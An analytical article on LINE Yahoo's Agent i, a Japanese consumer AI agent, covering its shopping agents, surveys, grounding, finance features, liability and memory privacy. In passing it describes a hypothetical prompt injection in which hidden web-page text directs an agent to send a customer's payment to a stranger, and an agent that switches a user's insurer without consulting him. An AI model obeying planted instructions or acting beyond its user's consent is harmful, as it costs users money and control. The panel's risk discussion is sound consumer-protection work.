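# Agent i: LINE Yahoo's AI agent for consumers and businesses

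## What LINE Yahoo launched and what it replaced

Agent i is an artificial intelligence service for the general public in Japan, launched by the internet company LINE Yahoo on 20 April 2026. It is built into LINE, a messaging app, and Yahoo! JAPAN, a web portal with a search engine, news and online shopping. Many people in Japan use these products every day. Users can ask about everyday matters, such as which rice cooker to buy or how to spend a weekend in Kyoto, and Agent i responds with follow-up questions, information and suggestions. The service was free as of July 2026.

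The company calls Agent i an "AI agent", a term that companies apply to very different things. An AI agent is software that works toward a user's goal over several steps and can act in other services, whereas a chatbot only answers messages and leaves the rest to the user. If someone wanted to have dinner with four friends, a chatbot might suggest a good evening and a restaurant, while an agent would check the calendar, ask the friends which dates suit them, choose one and book the table. Both run on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to interpret and produce language.

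By that definition, the Agent i of April 2026 was mostly a chatbot. LINE Yahoo (officially LY Corporation in English) more or less conceded this in its launch release, *An AI that supports everyday life is now available*, which described a service that answers questions and makes suggestions, and listed managing and carrying out tasks among the company's plans. Claw Times also judged, in its news summary *LINEYahoo Merges Two AI Assistants Into ‘Agent i’*, that the first version only retrieved information.

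At launch Agent i was also purely a web service, so nobody had to install anything new. Users can open it with one tap on an icon in each tab of LINE or next to the search box on Yahoo! JAPAN. The second placement is more interesting because it shows people an alternative to search when they are about to type keywords.

### The company and its earlier AI products

LINE Yahoo was formed in October 2023, when an internal reorganisation brought together Z Holdings, LINE Corporation and Yahoo Japan Corporation, according to LY Corporation's *History* (2026). The company is part of the SoftBank Group and has more than 100 services, from weather forecasts to shopping. Its payments subsidiary, PayPay, listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026. Despite the name, Yahoo! JAPAN is not a branch of the American Yahoo.

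LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN both had AI features a year before Agent i, but none of them carried out tasks on users' behalf. In April 2025, LINE Yahoo added an "AI Assistant" to the Yahoo! JAPAN app so users could explore a subject in conversation instead of searching repeatedly. In the same month, it added two features to LINE. "LINE AI" answered questions and generated images, and "LINE AI Talk Suggestions" helped users draft replies.

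Agent i merged AI Assistant and LINE AI under one brand. It is less clear what happened to Talk Suggestions, the reply helper. LINE Yahoo named only the other two products in its launch release, but according to a note on LY Corporation's history page, the April 2025 features were merged into Agent i, apparently including Talk Suggestions.

The older "LINE AI Assistant" has a similar name but is not one of the two products that LINE Yahoo listed as merged into Agent i. The company announced it in February 2024 and described it in LY Corporation's *‘LINE AI Assistant' Brings AI Power to LINE Messenger* (2024). It used models from OpenAI and others and came in free and premium versions, and users added it to LINE as a friend.

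### Why LINE Yahoo acted

LINE Yahoo gave its fullest explanation of Agent i on 17 July 2026, three months after the launch, at the sixth meeting of an expert panel of Japan's Consumer Commission, which is part of the Cabinet Office. The panel studies how the use of AI affects consumers. Its chair, Kozuka, said it had invited the company because of the new agent brand for consumers. LINE Yahoo sent 葭沢光伸, the senior executive officer who leads its AI agent business, to present for about twenty minutes and then take questions. Reporters attended and the public could watch online. The full minutes are in 消費者委員会's *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第6回） 議事録* (2026).

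The panel spent the first half of the afternoon discussing what can go wrong with agents. Kato, a member from Consumer Rights Japan, presented five hypothetical cases in which an agent fails its user. In one, a shopping agent buys a household's groceries from a shop the customer never chose, and the agent's provider quietly collects a commission. Kato added that Japanese consumer advice centres were not yet receiving such complaints. The members then asked LINE Yahoo how it keeps recommendations neutral, where the money will come from, what Agent i remembers, whether people might come to depend on it, and who is responsible for a wrong reply. The executive's answers are the company's own account, which the panel could not check against the software, but they are much more specific than the launch release.

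The executive said LINE Yahoo was acting because its established business grew out of keyword search, and AI is taking over the need that search used to meet. A slide in 葭沢's deck for the session, *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針* (roughly, "Overview and policy of LINE Yahoo's AI agents"), calls AI a disruptive innovation for web search and describes rebuilding the company's strategy around it as urgent. It also lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among companies that had already turned to AI. Later in the session, the executive said that a company which falls behind will not survive. Kato's answer to another member, given before the executive's presentation, illustrates the threat. Kato said young people in Japan call ChatGPT "Chappy" and tell each other to ask Chappy.

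So Agent i is primarily a defensive product. That is easy to believe, since companies rarely volunteer to a public body that their main business is in danger. But a company facing a panel that may propose rules also has an interest in saying that competitors force it to move fast.

The executive's second reason was that most people in Japan had not yet taken to AI. LINE Yahoo surveyed 10,000 people aged 18 to 69 across the country between 23 and 26 January 2026, and about 16% counted as routine users of AI. The slide doesn't show how the company found its respondents, but if it chose them at random, chance alone would shift the figure by less than one percentage point. The wording matters more because, as the executive described it, the survey was about whether people make good, convenient use of AI in daily life. Someone who asks a chatbot something twice a month could answer no, so 16%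 is probably well below the share of people who used AI at all. The figure was also already old by the time of the hearing, and the executive guessed that a new survey would find 20% or 22%.

The executive also conceded that the share would keep rising whatever LINE Yahoo did. If so, the survey does little to explain why Agent i was needed, but it does show who the company built it for. The executive told the panel that Agent i is mainly for people who would like to use AI as an agent but have not figured out how. This accounts for much of the design, which lets users tap options and answer the software's questions instead of writing elaborate instructions.

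LINE Yahoo's argument for shopping was more specific and came from an October 2025 survey. Of 546 people who shop online at least once a month, 27.11% found it hard to locate a product that suited them and 22.34% could not decide what their own requirements were. LINE Yahoo added the two figures and told the panel that about half of shoppers get stuck at this stage. But respondents could pick several answers, so the sum counts anyone who chose both twice, and the true share is between 27% and 49%. Another 44.69% reported no particular trouble. In a closer look at 290 respondents, nearly 83% had broken off or given up on a purchase at least once. The executive presented this as a finding about users in general, but the 290 may well be people who had already reported a difficulty. Even 27% would make this a plausible problem for LINE Yahoo to work on. The slides also offer a reasonable diagnosis,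 which is that the product usually exists but people get worn out deciding what to look for and how to compare it.

### The Domain Agents and the promises of launch day

LINE Yahoo divided Agent i by subject into specialised parts called Domain Agents. A question about a washing machine goes to one, and a question about tomorrow's rain goes to another. Each works with the company's own service in its field. The Weather agent, for instance, draws on Yahoo! JAPAN Weather.

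Agent i launched with seven Domain Agents, including test versions. LINE Yahoo named only three of them in its English release: Shopping, Outings (for sightseeing routes and plans) and Weather. Recipes and Car Selection were probably two of the others. In the same release, the company listed both among its additions for the following months, with an asterisk to show that they would extend an existing Domain Agent. Both also appear in the one full list of the seven, which Claw Times took from another outlet.

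The remaining two names on that list, interpersonal advice and work tasks, rest on that second-hand report. The first has some support from the July 2026 hearing, where a panel member, Otsuka, looked at LINE Yahoo's picture of the Agent i screen and remarked that it seemed open to questions about personal relationships. "Work tasks" is harder to reconcile with the executive's statement at the same session that Agent i did not cover the use of AI for business inside companies and that LINE Yahoo had no concrete plans for it. The work tasks agent may have had a narrower purpose than its English label suggests. It may have been meant for job hunting, since the executive mentioned job listings among the subjects the service covers, but this is a guess.

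LINE Yahoo promised three qualities for the whole, and it had delivered them to very different degrees in April 2026.

Agent i launched with icons and tappable options meant to make it easy to use. The release doesn't include any test of whether beginners find it easy.

The company's second promise, "accurate information and optimized recommendations", combines two promises. Accuracy was to come from the data of the company's own services and, later, from what businesses publish about themselves through their LINE Official Accounts. More than a million businesses have these accounts, which they use to message customers on LINE. A memory feature that did not exist yet was to tailor the recommendations to each user. It is better to judge accuracy and personal fit separately, because an answer can have one without the other.

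The third quality, execution, was still only planned. LINE Yahoo scheduled the first task features for around June 2026 and spoke of Agent i eventually handling reservations, purchases and follow-up. For businesses, a tool for building agents on LINE Official Accounts was due from the summer, and Agent i Biz, an agent for companies, was due in August.

The company committed to neutrality at the July 2026 hearing, where the executive said that Agent i would present product information neutrally and transparently and leave the decision to buy with the consumer. The launch promises did not include neutrality.

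### How many people it reaches and how many use it

Agent i's obvious strength is its icon in LINE, which puts it in front of a larger share of Japan's population than any start-up could pay to reach. LINE passed 100 million monthly users in Japan in December 2025, by LY Corporation's own count, in a country of a little over 120 million people.

In its coverage of the launch, Claw Times gave LINE 200 million monthly active users, twice that figure, and based its headline on the number. Japan has fewer people than that, so the number cannot count only LINE users in Japan. It may include users in other countries, or it may add LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN users together and so count most people twice; the article has no explanation. The Japanese figure is the relevant one for Agent i because, as the executive told the panel, the company designs the service around people who live in Japan, their customs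 and how they buy things.

Reach of this sort sets an upper limit on use but is a poor guide to actual use. The best available figure for actual use concerns the earlier products. Late in 2025, LINE Yahoo put the daily active users of its AI features at 8.6 million, according to Travel Voice's *LINE Yahoo integrates communication windows into AI agents*. Dividing this by the 100 million would not give the share of LINE users who used the company's AI, because the 100 million is a monthly figure. The 8.6 million also combines users of Yahoo! JAPAN's AI Assistant with users of the tool that suggests replies in LINE chats, and accepting a suggested reply involves much less than consulting an assistant about a purchase. The count excludes LINE AI, the question-and-answer feature that Agent i did absorb.

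Still, LINE Yahoo started in April 2026 with a large existing audience of 8.6 million people a day. That figure doesn't show how many of them moved to Agent i or how many of Agent i's users were new. At the July 2026 hearing, the executive said the company monitors how people use the service, partly for signs of unhealthy dependence, but gave the panel no user numbers. Any user count would need a definition. The icon sits in every tab of an app with 100 million users, so a monthly count would include the many people who tap it once out of curiosity. The share who return the next week would be more informative.

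### More Domain Agents and a separate app

Agent i grew from seven Domain Agents at launch to 25 by the end of July 2026, according to paymentnavi's *LINE Yahoo Launches “Shopping Lens” Feature That Lets Users Search for Products* (2026). The latest additions were an agent that suggests clothes to suit the weather, one for beauty and health, and one called "Zubatoku Navi". By November there were 40. On 24 September, LINE Yahoo opened an agent for *oshikatsu*, the Japanese word for the activities of devoted fans. It gathers news, events, tickets and merchandise for a favourite artist or character, though at first it covered only some artists. All these totals include test versions, and an agent for a subject as narrow as what to wear in the rain counts the same as one for shopping, so the rise from 7 to 40 reflects the service's breadth and is little evidence of its quality.

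On 10 November 2026, LINE Yahoo released Agent i as a standalone app for iPhone and iPad, with an Android version to follow, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、「Agent i」iOSアプリ提供開始* (2026). Until then, people used Agent i only through LINE or Yahoo! JAPAN. It can now have its own icon on the home screen, as ChatGPT and other rivals do. Users log in with a LINE account or a Yahoo! JAPAN ID, and some functions work without a login.

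Most of what the app does was already available on the web. CoRRiENTE's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」が独立アプリに。iPhoneやiPadから手軽に利用* (2026) describes two additions, a home-screen widget and phone notifications. From the widget, a user can start a chat, send a picture or speak a question. The notifications work with Agent i's task function, which watches for things such as news on a chosen keyword, a fall in a product's price or the announcement of an event. When it finds something, a notice appears on Agent i's top page, and if the user leaves the notice unread, the app sends an alert to the phone. The notifications matter more than the widget for an AI agent, because without the phone alerts users had to keep checking for results themselves.

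## How the Domain Agents find and choose answers

LINE Yahoo has explained its shopping agent in far more detail than any other Domain Agent. The executive used it as the main example at the July 2026 hearing, and 葭沢's slides on consumer features are almost entirely about it. Most public information about how Agent i finds answers is therefore about shopping for products such as air conditioners and rice cookers.

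### From a vague wish to a short list

When someone asks for a good air conditioner, the shopping agent acts like an assistant in a specialist shop and asks questions, such as how big the room is and what the budget is. It then uses the replies as search conditions to narrow the choice in a product database. LINE Yahoo calls this the shop-assistant function. On an ordinary shopping site, customers narrow the choice themselves by typing keywords again and again. The function should help most when people don't know which details matter. For example, a first-time buyer may not think to mention the size of the room, and could end up with an air conditioner too weak for it.

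The second function offers criteria for choosing. In the executive's example, someone wants a rice cooker but doesn't know how the models differ. The agent uses LINE Yahoo's data to suggest criteria such as the heating method, whether the machine can cook rice in different styles, or a favourite manufacturer. The executive called these close to a greatest common divisor, meaning they cover what most buyers have in common. Someone with an unusual need, such as a lid that opens with one hand, would probably still have to mention it themselves.

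The third function needs no request. Since 30 June 2026, the shopping agent has shown people who open it without a plan ready-made sets of products, such as one for a first camping trip or one for keeping cool in summer. They can swap items in and out. The executive compared this to window shopping and to the seasonal displays in a supermarket. A set might teach a beginner what fishing requires besides a rod. It might also lead people to buy things they had not planned to, so this function is the closest to advertising.

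The agent can also make suggestions in the middle of a conversation. The executive described a parent who asks for football boots because a child is taking up the sport. The agent can infer from this that the child will also need shin guards and long socks, and ask whether the parent already has them.

Once the agent has its conditions, it ranks the matching products. According to minutes from Japan's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), the ranking uses earlier users' purchases, searches, clicks and ratings. The agent then shows several of the top-ranked products. The executive said neither employees nor outside parties adjust the order, though whether the result is neutral also depends on how the service earns money.

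A panel member, Tanaka, asked what LINE Yahoo means by an "optimal" suggestion, since a product can be optimal for many purposes. The executive answered the rest of Tanaka's question but not that part. In practice, a product ranks as optimal if it fits the stated conditions and many other people have chosen it. This is reasonable if the conditions are good. For example, an air conditioner that suits the room and the budget, and that thousands of people bought and rated highly, is probably decent.

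Popularity is a less useful guide for buyers who differ from the average, and a new product starts with no purchases or ratings. Rankings can also reinforce themselves, because products near the top of a list attract clicks, and clicks help move products up. The executive didn't tell the panel how much each signal counts or whether LINE Yahoo corrects for this.

### What the shopping survey supports

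LINE Yahoo cites its October 2025 survey as evidence that people need this help. The company added overlapping answers to get its figure of "about half" of shoppers, and did the same to get 19.78% for a second group, those with only a vague need. In that group, 54 people wanted something as a diversion but had no idea what, 35 had a problem and didn't know what would solve it, and 19 were preparing for an occasion. One respondent wanted a product that would keep a cat quiet while its claws were clipped. Unprompted suggestions might help this group, which makes up between 10% and 20% of the 546 regular online shoppers, depending on how much the answers overlap.

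In a later, more useful survey question, LINE Yahoo asked 290 people what had troubled them most when deciding on a purchase. The counts add up to 290, so each person apparently gave one answer.

| Main difficulty | People (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Could not tell whether the price was fair | 71 |
| Too much information, or could not see the differences | 66 |
| Lacked confidence in the choice | 49 |
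| Results did not match what they wanted | 37 |
| Could not put the wish into words | 24 |
| Did not know where to start | 13 |
| Could not rank their own requirements | 12 |
| No particular difficulty, or something else | 18 |

A shop assistant who asks good questions helps most directly with finding words, getting started and ranking requirements. Only 49 people (17%) chose one of these difficulties. Nearly half chose price or too much information, which call for comparison. The slide similarly lists trust, fair prices and tiredness from comparing as the main obstacles. On this evidence, the comparison tables that the executive mentioned in passing may matter more than the dialogue that LINE Yahoo emphasizes.

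Of the same 290 people, nearly 83% had broken off or given up on a purchase. LINE Yahoo seems to have chosen them because they had reported a difficulty, since 302 of the 546 regular shoppers had done so. If the 290 all belong to the 546, at least 44% of regular shoppers had abandoned a purchase at some point. That is still a lot of people, but giving up once is a weak sign of trouble, because sometimes the right decision is not to buy.

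The survey began on the morning of 24 October and ran for less than fifteen hours. LINE Yahoo calls it a *shanai ankēto*, which usually means a survey of a company's own staff, although the executive spoke of users. If the respondents were employees of an internet company, they would not represent the beginners Agent i is for very well.

Sales on Yahoo! Shopping, the company's online marketplace, are better evidence that people will use such help. The marketplace has had its own AI agent, with a different name from Agent i, since February 2026. In May, LINE Yahoo added a feature that automatically compares several products and recommends one. washinmura.jp's *【Yahoo!ショッピング】AIが自動で複数の商品を比較し、最適な商品を提案する新機能「AIおまかせ比較」を提供開始* (2026) reports that the agent accounts for over 15% of transactions, and that the comparison cuts a process that could take days to as little as 60 seconds.

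A share of 15% after about three months is substantial, though the figure depends on what counts as a transaction through the agent. According to the same page, users of the agent were 1.5 times as likely to buy as non-users. This doesn't show that the agent causes purchases, because people who use it may already have intended to buy something. To measure the agent's effect, LINE Yahoo would have to offer it to a random half of its visitors and compare how often each half buys.

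### Where the facts come from

A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training, so when asked about air conditioners, it may give last year's price or invent a model number. The usual remedy is grounding, in which software first retrieves documents or database records, and the model then bases its answer on them and can cite them. The quality of the answer therefore depends heavily on which sources the software searches.

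Agent i looks first in LINE Yahoo's own databases. The executive said that competing shopping sites also supply their products to the database, after Magome, a panel member from the advertising company Dentsu Digital, assumed that the shopping data came from Yahoo! Shopping. The executive didn't name the competitors, but described them as the services that come to mind first, second, third or fourth when people in Japan want to buy something. This is good for users, who can see more products and prices, but it is a little surprising that rivals are helping a competitor build its shopping assistant.

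When the databases don't have enough information, Agent i uses LINE Yahoo's web search results. It favours pages that seem more reliable and names them in its reply. The executive said that the search ranking already places recent, trustworthy and first-hand information higher. The search engine's strengths and weaknesses therefore affect Agent i's answers. Official information that businesses supply through LINE is meant to be another source.

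Grounding should reduce invented products and outdated prices, as long as the shops keep their records current. Citations also let a user check a claim, which is impossible when a model answers from memory, as older chatbots often did. Kato told the panel about a 2024 study in which Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, found that conversational AI made up some answers and gave clear sources only about half the time.

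Several kinds of error remain. If a seller lists the wrong cooling capacity, an answer grounded in that listing will repeat it. The model can also misread a correct record, for instance by giving the price of the small version for the large one. An accurate answer can still omit an important fact, such as the cost of installation. Citations help with these errors only if people open the cited pages, and beginners who use Agent i to avoid searching may not.

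Planted information is a harder problem. In one of Kato's hypothetical cases, a web page contains hidden instructions that people can't see but an AI agent can read, directing it to send the customer's payment to a stranger. An agent that only recommends products can't lose money this way, but similar text could distort its recommendations. Fake reviews are a more ordinary version of the problem, and they matter here because ratings affect the ranking.

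Maruyama, the panel's deputy chair, asked in writing whether defences against false reviews and attacks on agents were already in place, and whether an agent is harder to fool than a person. The executive's first reply was about the speed of technology in general. When the chair repeated the second question, the executive said that, in their personal view, human sales staff have biases too, since they may earn a bonus for selling a particular product, and that people will have to learn when to trust AI. That is true, but it doesn't answer whether the defences were already in place.

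### Models, routing and guardrails

A partial answer appears in material from two and a half weeks earlier. LINE Yahoo presented the technology behind Agent i on 29 June 2026, at its conference Tech-Verse, as ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフーが語るAI「Agent i」の裏側、記憶をリアルタイム集約する新構想も* (2026) reported. The slides, LY Corporation's *Tech-Verse 2026_Keynote* (2026), list five guardrails, which are filters around the model:

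- Prompt injection, the name for hidden instructions of the kind in Kato's example
- Masking of personal data
- Detection of harmful content
- Detection of off-topic requests
- Information classification, which the slides don't explain

The first filter is relevant to Maruyama's question about attacks, although its name doesn't show how well it works. Judging by their names, none of the five filters checks whether an answer is true. Agent i seems to rely on grounding and the model itself for accuracy.

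The slides don't name any language model. They describe a system that sends difficult tasks to a remote model from an outside provider, tasks specific to one agent to a local model, and privacy-sensitive tasks to a model on the user's device. A question about rice cookers would presumably count as specific to one agent. LINE Yahoo presents this routing as a way to control costs, which makes sense because the service is free and the company pays for every answer. But if the system misclassifies a hard question as routine, a weaker model may answer it without the user knowing, which could lower the quality of the reply.

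OpenAI is a plausible outside provider of Agent i's models, because the comparison feature on Yahoo! Shopping uses OpenAI's models, as the 2024 LINE AI Assistant did. But neither fact confirms which models Agent i uses.

The keynote also describes an "MCP Hub" that links agents to LINE Yahoo's internal services and to outside tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for connecting language models to software. With such a hub, a team building a new agent doesn't have to write a separate connection to every database, which helps explain how LINE Yahoo could add agents so quickly.

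### From seven agents to forty

One keynote slide names 18 agents, some still in development. The first seven match Claw Times's launch list, except that the "work tasks" agent appears on the slide as "Work Advice". Advice about working life is much more consistent with the executive's statement that Agent i does not cover business use.

On 28 August, LINE Yahoo showed eight prototypes to the press and set a target of 40 agents by October, according to CoRRiENTE's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」8つのプロトタイプを公開。スクショ整理から予定管理、動画作成まで* (2026). There were 40 agents when CoRRiENTE reported on the standalone app on 10 November, so LINE Yahoo met the target on time or slightly late. The app had also been due in October.

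The company planned to start a task force on 1 September under its chief product officer, 慎ジュンホ, to halve development time, to as little as a month and a half, and build agents at ten times the existing rate. Agent i gained 18 agents in the 101 days from its launch to 30 July, a little over five a month, and 15 in the next 103 days. The pace had therefore not increased by November, although ten weeks is too short to judge a reorganisation. Ten times the earlier rate would mean more than fifty new agents a month, which is probably more than there are subjects that merit one.

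On 30 July, LINE Yahoo added Shopping Lens to its existing shopping agent, as ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、Agent iに「ショッピングレンズ」追加 写真で商品検索や価格比較* (2026) reported. A user photographs an object or picks a saved photo, and the AI looks for the same product or similar ones. paymentnavi's *LINE Yahoo Launches “Shopping Lens” Feature* (2026) describes the results as a catalogue that groups the shops selling each product with their prices, which the user can narrow by answering further questions. The feature covers home appliances, furniture, clothing and general goods. It addresses the most common complaint in the October 2025 survey, that prices are hard to judge, more directly than the shop-assistant dialogue does.

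The Recipes agent can also suggest dishes from a photo of the food in a refrigerator, a feature added in June, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフーのAIエージェント「Agent i」に新機能、冷蔵庫の食材画像からレシピを自動提案* (2026).

Grounding cannot correct a misidentified photo, because the error happens before the search begins. If the software mistakes a cheap copy for the branded original, or a jar of peanut paste for miso, it will retrieve accurate information about the wrong product. Shoppers can usually see the mistake in the results, but someone with a peanut allergy should double-check what the software identified.

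### When help with trading becomes advice

LINE Yahoo launched a Finance agent on 30 June 2026, and ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、「Agent i」に「ファイナンス」エージェント追加 投資判断をサポート* (2026) describes it as support for investment decisions. In its April launch release, LY Corporation had made the more ambitious claim that the agent would show share price movements at a glance and help users "identify the best time to trade".

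Replies about shares range from information, such as a price chart, to advice in the ordinary sense, such as "Sell this week." Many fall somewhere in between. For example, a remark that shares which drop this sharply have often recovered within a month may be accurate, but most people who read it will take it as a reason to buy. A reply is closer to advice the more clearly it points to an action on a particular share, and closer still if it takes account of the user's savings and plans. By this standard, the April plan is already advice even if the agent knows nothing about the user, because telling someone the best time to trade is recommending that they buy or sell at that time.

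LINE Yahoo's general defence, which the executive gave when discussing shopping, is that the AI supports a decision and the consumer makes it. This is reasonably convincing for products such as rice cookers but weak for investments, because a human financial adviser still gives advice even though the client makes the final decision.

The methods that make the shopping agent useful also help less here. A database can hold yesterday's share price but not the best time to sell, which the buyer and seller in a trade usually disagree about. Popularity would be a bad guide too. An air conditioner doesn't get worse when thousands of people buy it, but a share that thousands of people have just bought may have become too expensive.

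Kato raised this problem at the hearing with another hypothetical case, in which a woman wants to save ten million yen for a flat within five years. An AI agent studies her income and spending, then proposes a high-interest account and a credit card with cashback. Kato asked whether such an agent should meet the same regulatory requirements as a human adviser, and whether AI services should carry promotions for financial products at all. The panel did not settle either question.

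The Finance agent was 17 days old at that point, but Kato spoke before LINE Yahoo's presentation, and no one asked the executive about it afterwards. The executive did not mention finance when listing the subjects Agent i covers. A cautious version of the agent would explain terms, show past prices and gather news, but refuse to say when to trade. The phrase "support for investment decisions" could describe either that version or the one LINE Yahoo announced in April.

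### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Magome asked the executive whether the data supplier is responsible when product information is wrong. The executive accepted that LINE Yahoo is responsible for Agent i's answers because it generates them. If a cited page contains a scam or a plain falsehood, the executive said, the site that published it and LINE Yahoo both bear some responsibility, since LINE Yahoo chose to cite the page.

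For the air conditioner, this means that LINE Yahoo alone is at fault if the model misreads a correct product page, but LINE Yahoo and the page's publisher share the fault if the page is wrong. The executive was less clear about the case Magome had asked about, in which a shop enters a wrong figure in LINE Yahoo's database. The answer dealt mainly with cited websites, although the shopping agent searches the database first.

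The executive also did not say what accepting responsibility would mean for a customer with the wrong air conditioner, and did not mention refunds, compensation or a way to complain. Another absent member, Sakashita, had asked in writing whether consumers could contest an agent's judgement, and received only a general reply about balancing speed with caution. Kato had argued earlier that people whose decisions AI has distorted should face a lighter burden of proof. Without a measure like that, a customer might have to show what the agent wrote, that it was false, and that it led to the purchase.

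The executive said LINE Yahoo warns users not to take the answers at face value, because the AI sometimes lies. The warning is honest and useful, but it can become an excuse. According to Kato, Consumers International had criticised AI services designed on the assumption that a disclaimer makes bad information acceptable. The executive thought the warning works for now because most current users know AI well, and expected some later users to trust AI more than they trust people. But LINE Yahoo built Agent i for those later users, who are beginners.

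Mistakes of this kind already cause trouble outside shopping. At a February 2026 meeting between Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center and consumer groups, participants described a growing number of disputes in which people ask an AI about a problem, then call a public advice centre and complain when the adviser's answer differs. These cases concern AI in general, and Kato did not link any of them to Agent i.

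LINE Yahoo gave the panel no figures for how often Agent i is wrong. The service is free, so an outsider could measure this fairly easily by asking it a few hundred questions with known answers, such as the capacity of an air conditioner or the closing time of a museum. They could then trace each error to either a faulty source or the model's misreading of a good one. The executive used the same distinction to divide responsibility, so the test would also show how many errors are LINE Yahoo's responsibility alone.

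## Memory and the use of personal conversations

Agent i's memory consists of facts that it stores from a user's conversations and activity and uses in later answers. It needs these facts to tailor suggestions to that user, because rankings based on what thousands of other people bought work best for average customers.

### What memory adds

Even without memory, a chatbot can use the text of the current conversation. If someone mentions a budget of 30,000 yen and asks about rice cookers two messages later, the model can apply the budget because the earlier message is still part of its input. In a new conversation, the user would have to mention the budget again unless the chatbot had stored it in memory.

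Advertising profiles also last between visits, but they usually record behaviour, such as purchases and page views, with little about the reasons for it. Tanaka told the panel about buying a rice storage bin online and then getting recommendations for rice bins for some time, although hardly anyone needs a second one. Conversation could prevent this if the person mentioned that their old bin had broken, since that would show they needed only one replacement.

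Behaviour logs and memory overlap, although the executive drew a similar contrast between them. The executive said that buying football boots also creates a memory, and LY Corporation wrote in April that memory would tailor answers to users' "activity and settings". Agent i's memory therefore probably contains some of the same information as an advertising profile, plus what people reveal in conversation.

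The executive's example of the parent buying football boots involves both context and memory. The agent needs only context to ask about shin guards, because the parent has just mentioned the child's new hobby.

The agent then stores the facts that the user has a child, that the child wants to play football, and that the user has bought boots. If the parent mentions the child's younger brother in a later conversation, the agent can suggest a small, soft ball so that the two children can play together. To do this, it has to combine facts from separate conversations and guess that the brother will want to join in.

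That guess is much weaker than the one about shin guards, because nearly every player needs shin guards but the brother may have no interest in football. A wrong guess does little harm here, since the parent can ignore it, though some people will dislike even a correct one. The executive described the example as the thinking behind the design and said there was still room for improvement, so it is better evidence of LINE Yahoo's intentions than of what Agent i could do in July 2026.

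Stored facts also go out of date. The child's boot size will probably change within a year, and an agent using the old size would recommend the wrong pair. The LY Corporation keynote slides from Tech-Verse 2026 cover this under "memory lifecycle". The system is supposed to forget outdated or temporary facts, update changed preferences, retrieve relevant context and protect sensitive information.

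The slides call the store a "Memory Bank" and show a summarizer, a data store and a search engine among its parts. They don't explain the sequence, but it probably works like this:

1. The summarizer condenses a conversation into short facts.
2. The data store keeps them.
3. When the user asks something new, the search engine finds the relevant facts.
4. The software adds those facts to the model's input.

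If so, the language model itself holds no permanent information about the user. This would make deletion practical, because removing a record from a database is much easier than removing a fact from a trained model.

ケータイ Watch mentioned a new plan to gather memories in real time in its headline about the conference. This could be useful in a service with dozens of Domain Agents. Someone who tells the Outings agent about a trip with two small children could get suitable suggestions from the Shopping agent minutes later. Gathering memories in real time would also leave the user less time to delete a fact before another agent uses it.

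### What users can see and delete

Tanaka asked whether people who don't want an AI to detect their unstated needs have any choice. According to minutes from the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会), the executive said that Agent i shows users everything it remembers about them, lets them delete items, and does not store sensitive information such as health problems and allergies.

LINE Yahoo had promised memory by June 2026. Some version was probably running by the hearing on 17 July, since 葭沢's slides list memory among Agent i's features and the executive spoke of what it was not storing "at present". But it is unclear how much was available then, because the executive also said the company was still building memory, and the executive's wording on deletion could mean either that users can already do it or that they will be able to.

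The executive did not tell the panel the launch date, whether memory is on by default, or how long Agent i keeps a fact. The default probably matters most, because Agent i is for people who are new to AI, and they are unlikely to look for a settings page. If memory is on from the start, many of them will never open the list of stored facts. A time limit would help these users because old facts would expire automatically.

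Deleting a memory may also remove less than people expect. If the parent deletes the memory about football boots, the order presumably stays in the shop's purchase history. The original conversation may stay too, and the software could then extract the same fact again. The executive didn't explain what happens to the order record or the conversation.

A list of stored facts also can't show a guess the model makes on the spot, like the one about shin guards, so deleting memories only partly addresses Tanaka's question. Someone who doesn't want the agent to guess at all would need a way to turn guessing off, and the executive didn't mention one.

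### Health, third parties and relatives

The rule against storing health information is the stronger safeguard because it protects even people who never open the list. But the executive said only that it applied "at present", and LINE Yahoo has since moved further into health. The June keynote slide already named a "Healthcare" agent, and the "Beauty & Health" agent appeared by the end of July.

On 28 October, LINE Yahoo launched a meal-management agent. According to ケータイ Watch's *LINEに「食事管理エージェント」、写真を送ってAIがチェック* (2026), users send a photo of a meal and the agent analyses its calories and nutrients. They can also link the agent to a LINE Official Account to record and manage their daily meals from a LINE chat.

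A record of what someone eats every day is health information in the ordinary sense. Weeks of low-sugar meals may point to diabetes, and a sharp drop in calories may point to an eating disorder. The agent can't keep a food diary without storing this information. LINE Yahoo could treat the diary as something the user keeps on purpose and keep it separate from the memory that the other Domain Agents use. That would be sensible and consistent with what the executive told the panel, but only if the company actually keeps the two apart.

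Memories can also reveal health information indirectly, because they can include purchases. Someone who buys blood sugar test strips reveals about as much as someone who mentions having diabetes, but a filter that blocks statements about health might let the purchase through. Kato's presentation covered this type of risk. In 2025, UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, warned that companies could infer sensitive information about consumers, such as their health, political opinions or financial vulnerability.

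If Agent i stores no allergies, someone who can't eat shellfish has to say so every time they use the Recipes agent, and may get a recipe for prawn curry if they forget. Many people with allergies would probably prefer the agent to remember. A better rule would be to store an allergy only when the user explicitly asks.

Tanaka also raised the case of a user who is happy for the agent to notice a need but never wants the information passed to a third party. The executive's answer did not address this. Deleting the information is a poor solution because it also ends the suggestions the user wanted. Such a user needs to control who receives the information.

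Several companies could count as third parties. An outside provider whose model handles a difficult task would process any personal details in the request. The on-device model and the filter that masks personal data would help only if the software recognises what is sensitive. "Which ball is best for a four-year-old?" suggests that the family has a small child, although it looks harmless. Shops and advertisers would also find such facts valuable.

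One of Kato's hypothetical cases shows how a ban on sharing personal data can conflict with a task. A man tells his agent to switch him to better and cheaper providers, and not to share his personal data with third parties. When his car insurer raises its price, the agent moves him to another company and tells him afterwards. Kato emphasizes that the agent did not consult the man. But the new insurer would presumably need his details, so the agent could hardly have followed both instructions.

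The younger brother in the football example can't see or delete what Agent i stores about him, though his parent can, and he may not know that the record exists. Parents often tell shop assistants about their children, and nobody thinks they need permission, but a shop assistant soon forgets. A database can keep the fact for years and combine it with others.

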